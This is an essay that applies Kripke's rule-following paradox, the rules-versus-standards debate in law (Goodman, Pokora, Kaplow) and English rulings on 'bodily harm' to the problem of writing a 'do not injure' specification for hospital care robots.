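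The machine can also break down. If its wires melt or its gears slip, people call its answer wrong because it departs from what the designer intended, but a designer with unusual intentions could have wanted the gears to slip. So nobody can work out the intended rule from the machine, because they need to know the rule before they can say whether the machine is working. Wittgenstein had made the related point that when people say a machine's movements are in it from the start, they forget that its parts can bend, break or melt, and are using the machine as a symbol for one way of moving.

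Suppose a gripper's controller stores force in newtons as an eight-bit number, which runs from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. The gripper stops closing when the stored number exceeds 150. In a collision, the force jumps from 100 to 260 newtons between two readings, so the controller stores 4 and the gripper keeps closing. No part has failed. Starting again at 0 is a fault here only because the makers intended something else, and in a device that tracked positions around a dial, it would be what the designer wanted.

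This gives engineers a reason to keep the written requirement after they have built the machine, since they can't tell from the circuit which of its possible behaviours are faults. It gives them no reason to distrust automatic cut-offs, because they can predict fairly reliably from tests and physics what a machine will do.

### The sceptical solution and the replies

Kripke called the conclusion that no word means anything "insane and intolerable", and his Wittgenstein answers it with a "sceptical solution". On this view, no fact about Jones makes it true that he means plus, but people are justified in saying that he does if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. This practice helps people judge whom they can trust with arithmetic, such as a grocer who has to count out five apples. It needs a community, because for a man who has been alone since birth,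 whatever seems right to him is right.

Simon Blackburn objected that a community is no better off than an individual, because its dispositions are finite too and whatever seems right to it will be right. Paul Boghossian and others raise a different objection. If people may call Jones an adder only under certain conditions, the sceptic can ask what makes those the conditions, rather than some quus-like variant. The sceptical solution offers no good answer, because it starts from the premise that no fact could settle such a question.

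Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker rejected both Kripke's sceptical problem and his solution. They argued that his sceptic goes beyond doubting whether we can know what somebody means and denies that anybody means anything, which would make the sceptic's own words meaningless. In their view, section 201 presents the paradox as a mistake and corrects it, but Kripke overlooked the correction. They also held that a practice needs regularity over time but can involve just one person, so a lifelong castaway could follow rules. John McDowell agreed that Kripke had missed the correction but thought that following a rule was a communal practice. He argued that Kripke's search for a fact that determines what someone means fails because it assumes that anything in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can require one action and rule out another. Without that assumption, we can say that the walker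 at the signpost simply acts as her training in a custom has taught her.

McDowell's reply can look like a refusal to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), which its authors revised in November 2026, suggests that one can still ask what makes standards of correctness possible, even if understanding is not interpretation. It describes several recent attempts at an answer:

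- Jared Warren (2020) repairs the appeal to dispositions by restricting it to normal situations, in which the speaker is clear-headed and her proportion of wrong answers tends towards zero. The entry objects that someone who meant a quus-like function and kept getting it wrong would pass the same test.
- James Shaw (2023) argues that "plus" means addition because addition is the most regular and uniform continuation of the uses people clearly get right. He adapts an idea of David Lewis, who held that adding is a more natural thing to intend than quadding.
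- Alexander Miller (2024) treats the intention to add as a basic fact that nobody can explain in simpler terms. People can acquire it by training because human beings react to training in similar ways.

Philosophers have not settled on any of these explanations of why 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57, but nobody in the debate seriously proposes that the answer is 5.

### The crushed prosthetic arm

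Suppose a hospital keeps a log of accidents with its care robots, and staff record whether each one was an injury. No patient in the log has an artificial limb. Then a robot closes its gripper on a prosthetic forearm that a patient is wearing and crushes it, without marking her skin or causing her pain. Here are three definitions of "injure":

- **A:** to damage a person's living tissue.
- **B:** to damage a person's living tissue or an artificial body part they are wearing.
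- **C:** to damage a person's living tissue or, in any accident after today, anything they are wearing.

| Accident | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruised hip (in the log) | injury | injury | injury |
| Broken wrist (in the log) | injury | injury | injury |
| Torn sleeve (in the log) | no injury | no injury | no injury |
| Crushed prosthetic arm (new) | no injury | injury | injury |
| Torn sleeve (next month) | no injury | no injury | injury |

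The log rules out a definition that counts only broken bones, because staff recorded the bruise as an injury. It also rules out one that has always counted damaged clothes. But A, B and C all fit the log, and more than one definition would still fit a longer log. Kripke, in a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, says he had given himself only a finite number of examples, and whoever wrote "do not injure" is in the same position. The staff's reasons would help more than their verdicts alone. "No injury, because only her clothing was damaged" at least shows what they thought mattered, though it leaves open whether a prosthesis is more like a sleeve or a wrist.

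C is a definition of the quus kind. The hospital's staff would reject it immediately, and anyone with ordinary training would treat next month's torn sleeve like last month's. It also fails Shaw's test, because it changes at an arbitrary date. None of this decides between A and B, because both extend the log in a regular way. Wittgenstein's teacher could truthfully say that she would have answered "1002" if anyone had asked. But if someone had asked the people who wrote the robot's instructions about prosthetic arms, some might have chosen A, others B, and some might not have known.

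So the prosthetic arm exposes a gap in how people use the word "injure", the kind of gap Waismann and Hart called open texture. A complete answer to Kripke would not fill it. The hospital has to decide, and it has a good reason to choose B, since a patient whose prosthesis is crushed has lost the use of a hand. Someone will then have to decide whether crushing a prosthesis counts as injury when its owner has taken it off for the night.

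### What the paradox means for legal rules

Several American legal scholars thought Kripke's argument had large consequences for law. Charles Yablon examined those consequences in *Law and Metaphysics* (1987), a review of Kripke's book, and James Boyle and Mark Tushnet made similar arguments. In *Breaking the Rules* (1998), Arulanantham reconstructs their reasoning as an argument that legal rules never compel a judge to reach one result over another, because the rules consist of words and no fact fixes the correct use of a word.

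This argument applies to every case, so it can't explain why courts struggle with some and not others. If it shows that "No vehicles in the park" doesn't settle whether roller skates are banned, it also shows that the rule doesn't settle whether lorries are banned, and that "add 2" doesn't settle the next number. Bix, in *The Application (and Mis-Application) of Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations to Legal Theory* (1990), points out that Wittgenstein deliberately chose examples on which everyone agrees and asked what makes the agreed answer right. Hard cases in law are those on which people disagree. Hershovitz's 2002 article on the subject is titled *Wittgenstein on Rules: The Phantom Menace*.

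The objection is especially awkward for legal realists, who seldom want to say that all law is indeterminate. Brian Leiter, who defends a version of realism, limits the claim of indeterminacy mostly to appellate cases. *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* (Leiter Reports, 2024) describes a challenge from the legal philosopher Leslie Green, who asked how the realists' arguments can be limited to those cases. An argument from quus could not be limited in this way, because it would apply to every rule.

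Hard cases have more ordinary explanations. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that vague wording makes some of the law's requirements indeterminate, but not all. Bix mentions two other possibilities. The people involved may have different forms of life, or the key terms may evaluate things instead of describing them. "Injure" partly describes and partly evaluates, which may be why the prosthetic arm is harder to classify than the broken wrist.

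Arulanantham defends a version of the realists' conclusion without relying on Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. He accepts that Wittgenstein was not a sceptic about language, but argues that Wittgenstein's criticism applies wherever rules are supposed to generate correct answers, while Wittgenstein's remedy depends on particular features of everyday language and simple arithmetic. On this view, judges who disagree about a constitution can't appeal to a shared practice like the one that leads people to add in the same way.

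He also argues that a predictable result in an easy case doesn't show that a legal rule produced it. Everyone can predict that no judge will sentence a jaywalker to death, but the reason may be the judges' shared moral or political outlook. The source of the result matters to whoever loses a case, because citizens can vote for the people who make the rules but have no say in a judge's outlook.

This is a serious argument about legitimacy, but the paradox adds little to it. Arulanantham sets aside stop signs and speed limits, where people do agree in practice and Wittgenstein's remedy seems to work. For contested cases, his argument requires only that trained lawyers disagree, which anyone can observe without knowing the paradox. The fact that judges need training to apply a rule doesn't count against the rule, since on Wittgenstein's account every rule depends on training. Evidence that judges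 were following their politics instead of their training in the rule would count against it.

A related mistake is to expect too much of rules. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, described legal rules as all-or-nothing, dictating a result "come what may". *Wittgenstein, Dworkin and Rules* treats this view as an example of the confusion Wittgenstein diagnosed, and proposes to distinguish rules by their function in legal reasoning. To work as a rule, even a 50 km/h limit depends on drivers, police and courts measuring speed in the same way.

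The paradox therefore gives no special reason to think a safety specification is indeterminate when the people who apply it agree in their judgements. It is harder to say whose agreement counts. Arulanantham doubts that the shared habits of a small professional group can justify its decisions to people outside it, and the same doubt applies to robotics. Engineers who have all learned from the same accident log might adopt definition A without noticing that they had a choice, while patients with artificial limbs would have assumed B. Whoever writes the specification could discover this by putting new cases to both groups separately before the robot is used. A hospital that has not asked may first learn of the difference when a robot crushes someone's arm, whereas Wittgenstein's teacher could correct her pupil as soon as he wrote 1004.

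## The railway crossing cases and the choice between rules and standards

Somebody has to decide whether crushing a prosthetic arm counts as an injury, either before the robot starts work or after the accident. American judges faced the same choice when drivers died or got hurt at railway crossings. In two cases the railway pleaded contributory negligence, a doctrine that barred people from recovering damages for an accident if their own carelessness helped cause it. So each court had to decide how much care a driver must take before crossing a track he can't see.

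### Goodman and the duty to get out and look

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927) arose from a death at a railway crossing. Nathan Goodman was driving a truck east in daylight toward a crossing he knew well, and had slowed to five or six miles an hour about forty feet from the track. A building 243 feet up the line blocked his view, and his widow argued that he could not see past it until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. A train going at least sixty miles an hour killed him.

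At that speed a train covers 88 feet a second, so an engine level with the building would reach the crossing in under three seconds. The truck needed two to three seconds to cover its last twenty feet.

A jury found for the widow, and the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Holmes did not dispute that Goodman had done all he could in the final moments, but held that he was at fault for not slowing or stopping earlier. Holmes wrote that a driver knows "he must stop for the train, not the train stop for him". A driver who can't otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle, although Holmes added that stopping and looking would usually be enough.

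Holmes accepted that juries generally decide what due care requires, but he thought that where the standard is clear, courts should settle it "once for all". By "standard" he meant a fixed requirement, which Kaplow would call a rule. Decades earlier, in *The Common Law* (1881), he had already argued that judges who have watched juries decide many similar accidents should in time be able to state the answer themselves. Holmes saw a safety rule as a way to settle a recurring question, so that drivers could know the answer beforehand and two juries could not disagree about the same conduct.

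### Pokora and the layout of the tracks

John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, was driving west across four railway tracks that ran along a city street: a switch track, then the main line, then two more switches. He stopped, looked north and listened. Box cars on the switch track hid the main line, and he heard neither bell nor whistle. He drove on, still listening, and a passenger train hit him at 25 to 30 miles an hour. The trial judge applied *Goodman* and ordered a verdict for the railway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934).

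Justice Benjamin Cardozo's opinion depends on a few measurements. The switch track was eight feet from the main line, but a locomotive overhangs its rail by perhaps two and a half or three feet, which left little more than five. The box cars on the switch track overhung their rail too. Pokora sat at least five feet behind the front of his truck, so by the time he could see past the box cars, the front was probably already in the path of a train. The railway argued that from two feet farther back he could have seen 130 or 140 feet of the main line. Cardozo replied that this would not have helped if the train was 150 feet away, a distance that a train at thirty miles an hour covers in about three and a half seconds.

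Cardozo concluded that getting out to look, as Holmes had said drivers should, is an uncommon precaution, very likely to be futile and sometimes dangerous. If Pokora had left his truck on the switch track, a locomotive might have pushed the box cars into it. If he had left it at the kerb, he would have had to walk to the main line, look, walk back and drive forward. If getting back and driving to the main line took fifteen seconds, a train at thirty miles an hour would have covered 660 feet, so seeing an empty track would have given him little assurance that he could cross safely.

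The Court left it to a jury to decide whether Pokora had been careful. The jury could consider the line of cars waiting behind him and his reasons for trusting his ears. One reason was a statute that required trains to sound a bell and whistle from eighty rods before a crossing. Eighty rods is a quarter of a mile, which gives thirty seconds' warning of a train at thirty miles an hour. So a precise rule for railways helped determine what was reasonable for drivers.

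Cardozo agreed that Goodman's widow should have lost. Goodman could have plainly seen the train over the last eighteen feet before the track, about two seconds at his speed, but he failed to look. The remark about getting out of the car was therefore unnecessary to the decision, and the Court limited it.

Cardozo accepted that courts could set safety rules, but he thought they should take them "from the facts of life", meaning the precautions that sensible people already take, and impose them only where failure to comply is so plainly negligent that no candid person could disagree. Drivers did not habitually get out at crossings, so Holmes had invented a precaution. His rule fit Pokora's case badly because, although its wording was clear, following it might have made Pokora less safe.

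Ordinary habits may be careless, and a court that only records them can't improve them. This approach also gives little help with new machines such as care robots, because people have no long-established habits for living with them. Cardozo advised courts to be especially slow to make rules in such cases, since the rules would be "artificially developed, and imposed from without".

### When the content arrives, and how much of it

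The choice between judge and jury can be restated as a question of cost. Kaplow argued in 1992 that a rule usually costs more to create than a standard, but that people can apply it more cheaply, both when they decide how to act and when they judge the act later. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) illustrates this with water pollution. A government can pay for studies and then list the substances that nobody may release, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and leave courts to decide which ones are hazardous after somebody has released them. The list saves every factory from doing its own research, and factories that know the law are more likely to obey it.

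Rules and standards differ by degree. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a particular government study of toxic substances, the word "hazardous" works almost like a list, even if the statute is written as a standard.

Kaplow separates the time at which a command gets its content from the amount of detail it contains. A rule can be simple, like a speed limit, or complicated, like a tax code. Standards vary too, since a jury applying "reasonable care" might hear one witness or weeks of expert evidence. Kaplow rejects the common assumption that standards are subtler than rules because a judge can consider anything. He objects that judges and juries have limited time, and nobody commissions a dozen studies for an ordinary dispute over a small sum. A regulator who expects to govern thousands of cases can justify commissioning them, so a rule may take more of the relevant facts into account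 than a jury does.

This weakens Cardozo's argument. His examples show that "get out and look" was too simple, but they don't show that only a jury could do better. A legislature could have required drivers to get out only where the track was straight, the truck could stand clear of every line, and the walk was short. Such a rule would have met most of his objections, but few drivers would have remembered it. Kaplow argues that detail improves behaviour only when people find it worth learning. For example, most drivers will ignore a complicated scheme for routing dangerous cargo, but the haulage firms that carry such cargo will study it.

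Kaplow's analysis also counts against the way Holmes made his rule. A precedent partly converts a standard into a rule, but the court that sets it may have learned only the facts of one accident. It would have learned more by commissioning a study of crossings. Legislatures and regulators often revise detailed rules, so there was no need to settle the matter "once for all", and the instruction to get out lasted less than seven years.

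### The break-even sum

As an invented example, suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 each time somebody uses it, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 per use. After $n$ uses, the rule has cost $1000 + n$ and the standard has cost $100 + 10n$. The totals are equal after 100 uses, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

| Uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
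| 10 | 1,010 | 200 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 10,000,100 |

A "use" is any occasion when someone has to work out what the command requires. Most uses never reach a court, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how often a command is used. Kaplow points out that a rule may lead countless people to comply with little effort and so produce very few disputes, while some of the many negligence disputes involve situations that were unlikely ever to arise. The choice between a rule and a standard depends instead on how often the same kind of situation recurs. Kaplow would write rules for the waste fluids of dry cleaners and garages, which handle the same substances every day, and might leave a rarely used chemical to a standard.

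On this account, Holmes and Cardozo disagreed about whether all crossings with a blocked view are the same kind of situation. If they are, one rule will serve many thousands of drivers. But if the right precaution depends on the number of tracks, where a truck can stop and the traffic behind it, a rule for any one combination of these may get little use.

The sum so far leaves out mistakes. Suppose that the rule gives the wrong result in one use out of a hundred and that each mistake costs 500. That adds 5 to the average cost of using the rule, and if the standard never goes wrong, the break-even point rises from 100 uses to 225. If each mistake costs 900 or more, the rule never becomes cheaper. But people who apply standards also make mistakes, so a fair comparison needs both error rates. In general the break-even point is

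$$n^* = \frac{F_R - F_S}{(c_S + e_S) - (c_R + e_R)}$$

where $F$ is the cost of writing the command, $c$ the cost of each use, $e$ the average cost of mistakes per use, and the subscripts stand for the rule and the standard. The formula assumes that the rule costs more to write and that the denominator is positive. If the denominator is zero or negative, no amount of use will make the rule worth writing.

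Cardozo's opinion can be read as a claim about $e_R$. Getting out of the car wastes a careful driver's time and may also put him in front of a train. Cardozo says much less about $e_S$, the harm done by drivers who trust their own judgement and get it wrong.

### Bad fits and the people who apply the command

A rule makes mistakes by being over-inclusive or under-inclusive. *The Death of Law?* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) uses the blood-alcohol limit for drivers to show why lawmakers accept both. Suppose the limit is meant to keep dangerously impaired people off the road while leaving everyone else free to drive. Alcohol affects some people more than others, so a single limit stops some drivers who are fit to drive and permits others who are not. An offence of driving when "unduly dangerous" would match the purpose perfectly, but police and courts would find it very hard to judge how impaired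 a driver was, and some would judge badly or unfairly.

Endicott and Yeung also show that a precise command can still be unpredictable for the person who has to obey it. Drivers can follow a speed limit by reading the speedometer, but a blood-alcohol limit guides them poorly because they can't see the number. It is mainly useful to police officers with breathalysers. Similarly, a robot with a force sensor can follow a limit on the force in its gripper, but a limit on the pressure inside a patient's skin may only help the investigator who examines the bruise afterwards.

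Standards are less predictable than rules for almost everyone. Montana once required drivers only to keep to a reasonable speed, and the state's highest court struck the law down in 1998 as too vague. Kaplow notes that uncertainty about what counts as negligent can lead people to take too much care, because slightly more care may free them from all liability. A manufacturer that fears a jury verdict, for example, might make a robot so cautious that it is useless. Very great uncertainty can instead lead people to take too little care.

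But predictability also helps people who want to get around a command. Kaplow gives tax evasion as an example, since a taxpayer who knows exactly where the line is can arrange their affairs just outside it. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, find a related effect in a model of enforcement. When a state fails to enforce a rule, people see that it lacks the means and break the rule with impunity. When it fails to enforce a standard, they can't tell whether it was unable to act or thought nobody had broken the law, so they may keep complying.

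The number of errors a standard produces depends largely on who applies it. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer treats rules as a way of allocating power between the people who write them and the people who apply them. If the people applying a rule are ignorant, biased or in a hurry, even a rule that fits its purpose badly may produce fewer wrong results than letting them act on that purpose directly. The jury in *Goodman* had found for a widow against a railway company, and Holmes evidently thought that a judge would assess the driver's conduct better. Cardozo was willing to rely on a jury because what a prudent person does is a matter of everyday experience.

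Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, argues that the choice between rules and standards involves more than accuracy. He says people who prefer rules tend towards individualism, the view that everyone may look after their own interests within fixed limits, while people who prefer standards tend towards altruism, the view that people owe each other some consideration and sacrifice. The crossing cases fit this fairly well. Holmes left the driver to protect himself, while Cardozo asked what the driver could expect of the railway, including whether it had to do more than sound the bell and whistle when it knew box cars were blocking the view. Still, many people choose rules in one area and standards in another without changing their view of human relations, and the costs that Kaplow describes seem enough to explain why.

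Distrust does not always justify a rule, because the people who apply it can evade it. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Problems with Rules* (1995) that rigid rules can lead people to exercise discretion in secret. A police officer who thinks a rule is senseless may quietly decline to enforce it, and nobody reviews that choice because it is never officially acknowledged. Similarly, if a robot's force limit keeps stopping it in the middle of a transfer, hospital staff could switch the limit off.

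### Rules with an escape clause

A drafter can also combine a rule with a standard. Holmes's instruction did this, since a driver had to get out only if he could not "be sure otherwise", and deciding what counts as being sure takes judgement. At the time, courts in Pennsylvania and a few other states required drivers to stop at every crossing, however clear the view. Most courts combined the two forms by requiring drivers to look and listen but usually letting a jury decide whether they should also have stopped.

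The most familiar mixture is a rule with an escape clause, such as "do not grip a patient at more than 2 megapascals unless a gentler grip would let them fall". The hard-padded robot, which needs 3.8 megapascals to hold its patient, could then catch the patient. The clause is worth having if people seldom need to consider it. Using the figures above, if they need to consider it in two uses out of a hundred, at a cost of 10 each time, the average cost per use rises from 1 to 1.2. If the clause instead read "unless the circumstances justify it", people might have to consider the circumstances every time, and the rule would then cost at least as much to use as a standard.

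An escape clause is easy to apply only if its trigger is easy to recognise. "The patient is falling" is a good candidate because it describes a fact that a robot can try to detect. But the trigger is only as reliable as the detection, and a false alarm would permit a hard grip on somebody who was in no danger.

The drafter must also decide who may invoke the clause. A robot might be allowed to exceed the limit on its own during a fall but need a nurse's permission otherwise. A nurse has time to consider an awkward transfer from bed to chair, but not to approve a grip while a patient is falling. Letting the robot decide in an emergency means trusting it when its mistakes could do the most harm, so the exception should probably have its own upper limit.

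### Directives worked out by machine

In *Adherence to Precedent*, a lecture published in 1921, Cardozo described the ideal legal system as a code "at once so flexible and so minute" that it would supply the right rule for every situation in advance. He thought life was too complex for anyone to write one. Casey and Niblett argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that machines will make something close to such a code possible.

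Casey and Niblett predict that lawmakers will state a goal and machines will translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for different situations. When someone faces a legal choice, a machine will pick the command that fits and send it to them. This command, which they call a "micro-directive", is as clear as a rule and fits the circumstances as closely as a good application of a standard, so they expect the trade-off between rules and standards to disappear. In the break-even formula, the costs of each use and of mistakes would both become small, and the machine would do most of the writing.

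*Self-Driving Contracts*, which Casey and Niblett published the same year, describes the parts such a system needs. One part predicts which action will best achieve the goal in a given situation, another monitors the world for that situation, and a third sends people instructions. Their early example is car insurance whose price changes automatically with data from a device in the car. They expected public law to change more slowly than contracts because people distrust constant monitoring by the government.

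An automatic crossing gate is a crude version of the same idea. An approaching train sets off the lights and lowers the barrier, so the driver gets an order that depends on where the train is and doesn't need to get out and look. A gate would have helped Pokora more than either judge's opinion. It works because the question is narrow. Almost everyone agrees that a driver should wait for a train, so the equipment only has to detect whether one is coming.

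"Do not injure" is harder to automate. A machine might predict that a hard grip has a 60% chance of bruising a patient and that letting go has a 20% chance of breaking a hip. It can't work out from those predictions how many bruises are as bad as a broken hip. Hart separated ignorance of fact from indeterminacy of aim, and prediction mainly helps with ignorance of fact. Casey and Niblett could reply that lawmakers would have to state the trade-off openly, which would be better than hiding it in the word "reasonable". That is a good reply, but lawmakers would still have to choose between a rule and a standard when they write the goal. They can fix the trade-off in advance, as in a rule, or tell the machine to "minimise harm" and let it weigh the injuries as cases arise.

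New kinds of case cause a further problem, because a machine that learns from a hospital's accident log has the same evidence as the staff, and that evidence did not settle whether a crushed prosthetic arm was an injury. The machine will produce an answer anyway. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, discusses the danger that such directives will be brittle. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* predicts that most efforts to rewrite legal rules as computer code will fail, because code removes the ambiguity and flexibility that legal language depends on. This objection is strongest against code that people write line by line. A system that learns from examples can be flexible, but its behavior is then harder to predict.

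Better prediction might also favour standards over micro-directives. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that as computers make it easier to predict how courts will apply a standard, the main disadvantage of standards shrinks. If prediction cut the cost of using the standard in the earlier example from 10 to 2, the rule would need 900 uses to break even instead of 100. Courts would still apply the standard to new facts, and people would have better advice about it.

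Endicott and Yeung make the different objection that even with excellent predictions, government by micro-directive would replace law with management. In their view, a state should treat people as able to run their own lives, and its officials should be able to give reasons for what they require. If a woman dies without a will, a computer might infer from her online activity, perhaps quite accurately, who she would have wanted to have her property. But the law of wills exists to let her make that decision, and satisfying an inferred preference is not a substitute. Endicott and Yeung do not reject all micro-directives. They accept, for instance, that a machine's assessment of whether a particular driver is impaired might replace the single alcohol limit.

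A care robot has no life of its own for the state to respect in this way, so their argument doesn't prevent its makers from controlling its every movement. But the argument does apply to the patient. Predicting from her medical records that she would accept a bruise to avoid a fall is not the same as asking her, and in most cases somebody could have asked when she moved in. The argument also applies to the manufacturer, which should be able to give her family a better reason for why the robot gripped so hard than that the model calculated it was best.

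### One specification for a whole fleet

Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 care robots, and each applies "do not injure" 200 times a day, for a total of two million uses. If those uses were spread evenly over the day, the fleet would pass the break-even point of 100 uses in about five seconds. With the other figures unchanged, the manufacturer could spend 18 million instead of 1,000 on writing the rule and still break even on the first day.

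Rules for robots can also be far more detailed than rules for people, because a robot can easily store forty exceptions about railway crossings that a driver won't memorise. But engineers have to test how the exceptions interact, and the nurses who work beside the robot need to predict what it will do. A good specification might therefore set detailed limits on force and speed but use very simple rules for the behaviour people rely on, such as stopping when somebody presses the red button.

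The same scale also makes standards cheaper to apply. If a single AI model judges each situation for the whole fleet, each use takes a little computing time rather than a person's attention. Suppose this lowers the standard's cost per use to 1.01, compared with 1 for the rule. The rule then needs 90,000 uses to break even, which the fleet reaches in just over an hour. The cost of writing hardly matters in either case, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether a rule or a standard leads to fewer and less serious injuries.

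On Kaplow's account, a command is rule-like only to the extent that people can know its content in advance. Fixing a shared model before the robots go to work therefore doesn't by itself turn the standard into a rule, because nobody knows how an untested model will handle a crushed prosthesis. Testing the model on many such cases and publishing the results would make it more like a rule. The manufacturer may also need both a rule and a standard, since a court can still ask after an accident whether the specification itself was reasonable, much as workplace law backs up detailed limits with general duties.

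Scale also changes Cardozo's argument that extraordinary situations should not be subject to tests designed for ordinary ones. A situation that one robot encounters once in ten years will arise almost three times a day in a fleet of 10,000. By Kaplow's reasoning, that is frequent enough to justify a specific rule, and the manufacturer will soon have enough examples to write one. Robots therefore need a general standard mainly for the first few occurrences of each new situation, before anyone has had time to write a rule for it.

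Those first occurrences can do a lot of damage, because every robot has the same specification. A bad verdict in a negligence case ordinarily decides one dispute, and the next jury may decide differently. A rule that gives the wrong result once in 100,000 uses will do so about twenty times a day across the fleet until somebody notices. A shared model that misapplies a standard will also repeat its mistake across the fleet. Drivers waited more than six years for the Supreme Court to limit *Goodman*. The manufacturer can correct the whole fleet overnight, but a faulty correction will spread just as quickly.

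Manufacturers can reduce this risk by trying each revision on a small group of robots first. But a situation that one robot meets once in ten years will come up only about every five weeks among a hundred robots, so a short trial could easily miss it. Manufacturers can stage such situations in a laboratory or a simulation if somebody has already thought of them or seen them.

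## How courts extended "bodily harm" and "bodily injury" to new kinds of harm

Courts usually consider a new kind of harm only after somebody has suffered it. English judges have had to decide several times what counts as "bodily harm" under the Offences against the Person Act 1861, which is about as close as any statute comes to "do not injure". Section 47 punishes an assault that occasions "actual bodily harm", section 20 punishes anyone who "inflicts" grievous (really serious) bodily harm, and section 18 punishes anyone who causes such harm intentionally. Parliament did not define "bodily harm", and psychiatry was still a new field in 1861.

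### The student who climbed out of a window

In May 1991 a woman in London found that her engagement ring was missing. She suspected Sidney Martins, a French student who lodged in her mother's house, although nothing connected him with the loss. Her fiancé, Mike Chan Fook, interrogated Martins, dragged him upstairs and locked him in a second-floor room. Martins tied knotted sheets to the curtain rail and climbed out of the window, but the rail broke and he fell, fracturing his wrist. Martins said Chan Fook had also hit him, which Chan Fook denied.

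The prosecution argued that even if Chan Fook had never hit Martins, he had frightened him so badly that the fright itself was bodily harm. It did not rely on the fall. The judge told the jury that a "hysterical or nervous condition" could be bodily harm, and the jury convicted. Three Court of Appeal judges quashed the conviction in *Regina v Mike Chan Fook* (1993), which lawyers call *Chan-Fook*.

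Lord Justice Hobhouse accepted that bodily harm can include psychiatric injury, because a person's body includes the nervous system and the brain. But he held that it does not include fear, distress or panic, or any state of mind that is not evidence of an identifiable clinical condition. If the defence disputes the illness, the prosecution must call an expert to prove it, and no expert had testified about Martins.

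Medical science supports counting mental illness as bodily harm better than it supports excluding fear. Fear happens in the brain just as depression does, so if a basis in the brain were enough for bodily harm, fear would qualify too. Hobhouse stopped at illness partly because of how the law grades offences. A person can commit common assault, the least serious of them, just by making somebody expect immediate violence. If the victim's fear were itself bodily harm, almost every such assault would also be the more serious offence of assault causing bodily harm, and the grading would mean little.

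The same reasoning applies to a care robot. If "injure" includes frightening someone, a robot that startles a patient violates the prohibition, as does one that breaks the patient's hip. The makers may well want to prevent both, but they would need a separate instruction about fright to keep the prohibition on injury useful.

### Silent telephone calls

Over three months in 1994, a man named Ireland repeatedly telephoned three women, mostly at night, and said nothing or breathed heavily. The following year, a man named Burstow harassed a woman who had ended their relationship. He made silent and abusive calls, left offensive cards in her street, photographed her family, and kept turning up at her home and workplace. Neither man touched anyone, but Ireland's victims suffered psychiatric injury and Burstow's developed severe depression. Both men pleaded guilty, received three years in prison,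 and appealed on the law to what was then the United Kingdom's highest court.

The defendants lost their appeals to the House of Lords in *Regina v. Burstow, Regina v. Ireland* (1997). Lord Steyn gave the leading opinion and began with the need to protect women from silent telephone calls. Newer statutes didn't deal with the problem well. One made it an offence to misuse the telephone system to cause annoyance or anxiety, but its maximum sentence was six months, and a new Act against harassment was not yet in force. So he turned to the Offences against the Person Act 1861.

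Counsel for the two men argued that "bodily harm" in an 1861 Act could not include psychiatric injury. Steyn agreed that the legislators would not have had such injury in mind, but he thought this made no difference because the Act was "always speaking", meaning that courts should apply its words in the light of present knowledge. He took the phrase from Lord Thring, a Victorian draftsman who had urged his colleagues to write statutes that way. Psychiatrists now recognise anxiety and depressive disorders as illnesses that affect the central nervous system, so Steyn held that "bodily harm" includes them. Like Hobhouse, he excluded ordinary fear and difficulty in coping with everyday life.

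He thought that some statutes are not "always speaking". When a statute deals with a particular grievance, courts may need to read it as people would have read it at the time. In *The Longford* (1889), for example, judges held that the word "action" in an old statute did not cover a kind of Admiralty claim, because the Admiralty Court had not been one of "His Majesty's Courts of Law" when Parliament passed the statute.

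Reading a statute as always speaking can mean applying it to several kinds of change. Medical knowledge may improve while the words keep their meaning, as when doctors learn that an illness they thought purely mental involves the brain. People may start using a word differently, or someone may find a new way to do an old wrong, such as threatening people by telephone. Lord Hope, who agreed with Steyn, relied on all three when he said that the Act used ordinary English words, which judges could give their present-day meaning and apply to new medical knowledge and new ways of causing harm.

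Only part of a robot's prohibition can be "always speaking", meaning that it is read in light of current knowledge. If doctors discovered that repeated light pressure damages nerves, people could read "do not injure" as covering that damage without rewording it. But a pressure limit of 3.9 megapascals in the robot's program would stay the same until somebody revised it.

### Harm without contact

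Once psychiatric illness could be bodily harm, Burstow's appeal depended on the word "inflict" in section 20. Section 18 uses "cause" instead, and his counsel argued that nobody can inflict harm without applying force to the victim's body, directly or indirectly. Steyn replied that the difference in wording was not evidence of what Parliament wanted. Greaves, who drafted the Act, had explained in a commentary that he assembled it from older statutes without rewriting them, and had warned readers not to draw conclusions from differences in phrasing. In any case, Steyn thought that people now speak naturally of inflicting psychiatric injury.

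Steyn relied on the drafter's commentary here only to answer an argument that itself depended on Parliament's intention, so he did not contradict his earlier statement that the drafter's intention was immaterial to "bodily harm". His treatment of precedent is less convincing. In *R v Clarence* (1888), a man who knew that he had a venereal disease passed it to his wife, who did not know, and the judges decided by nine to four that he had not "inflicted" harm on her. Steyn did not overrule the decision but said that it no longer helped, because the judges had not been considering psychiatric injury. If Burstow inflicted harm from a distance, it is hard to see why a man who made his wife ill by physical contact did not.

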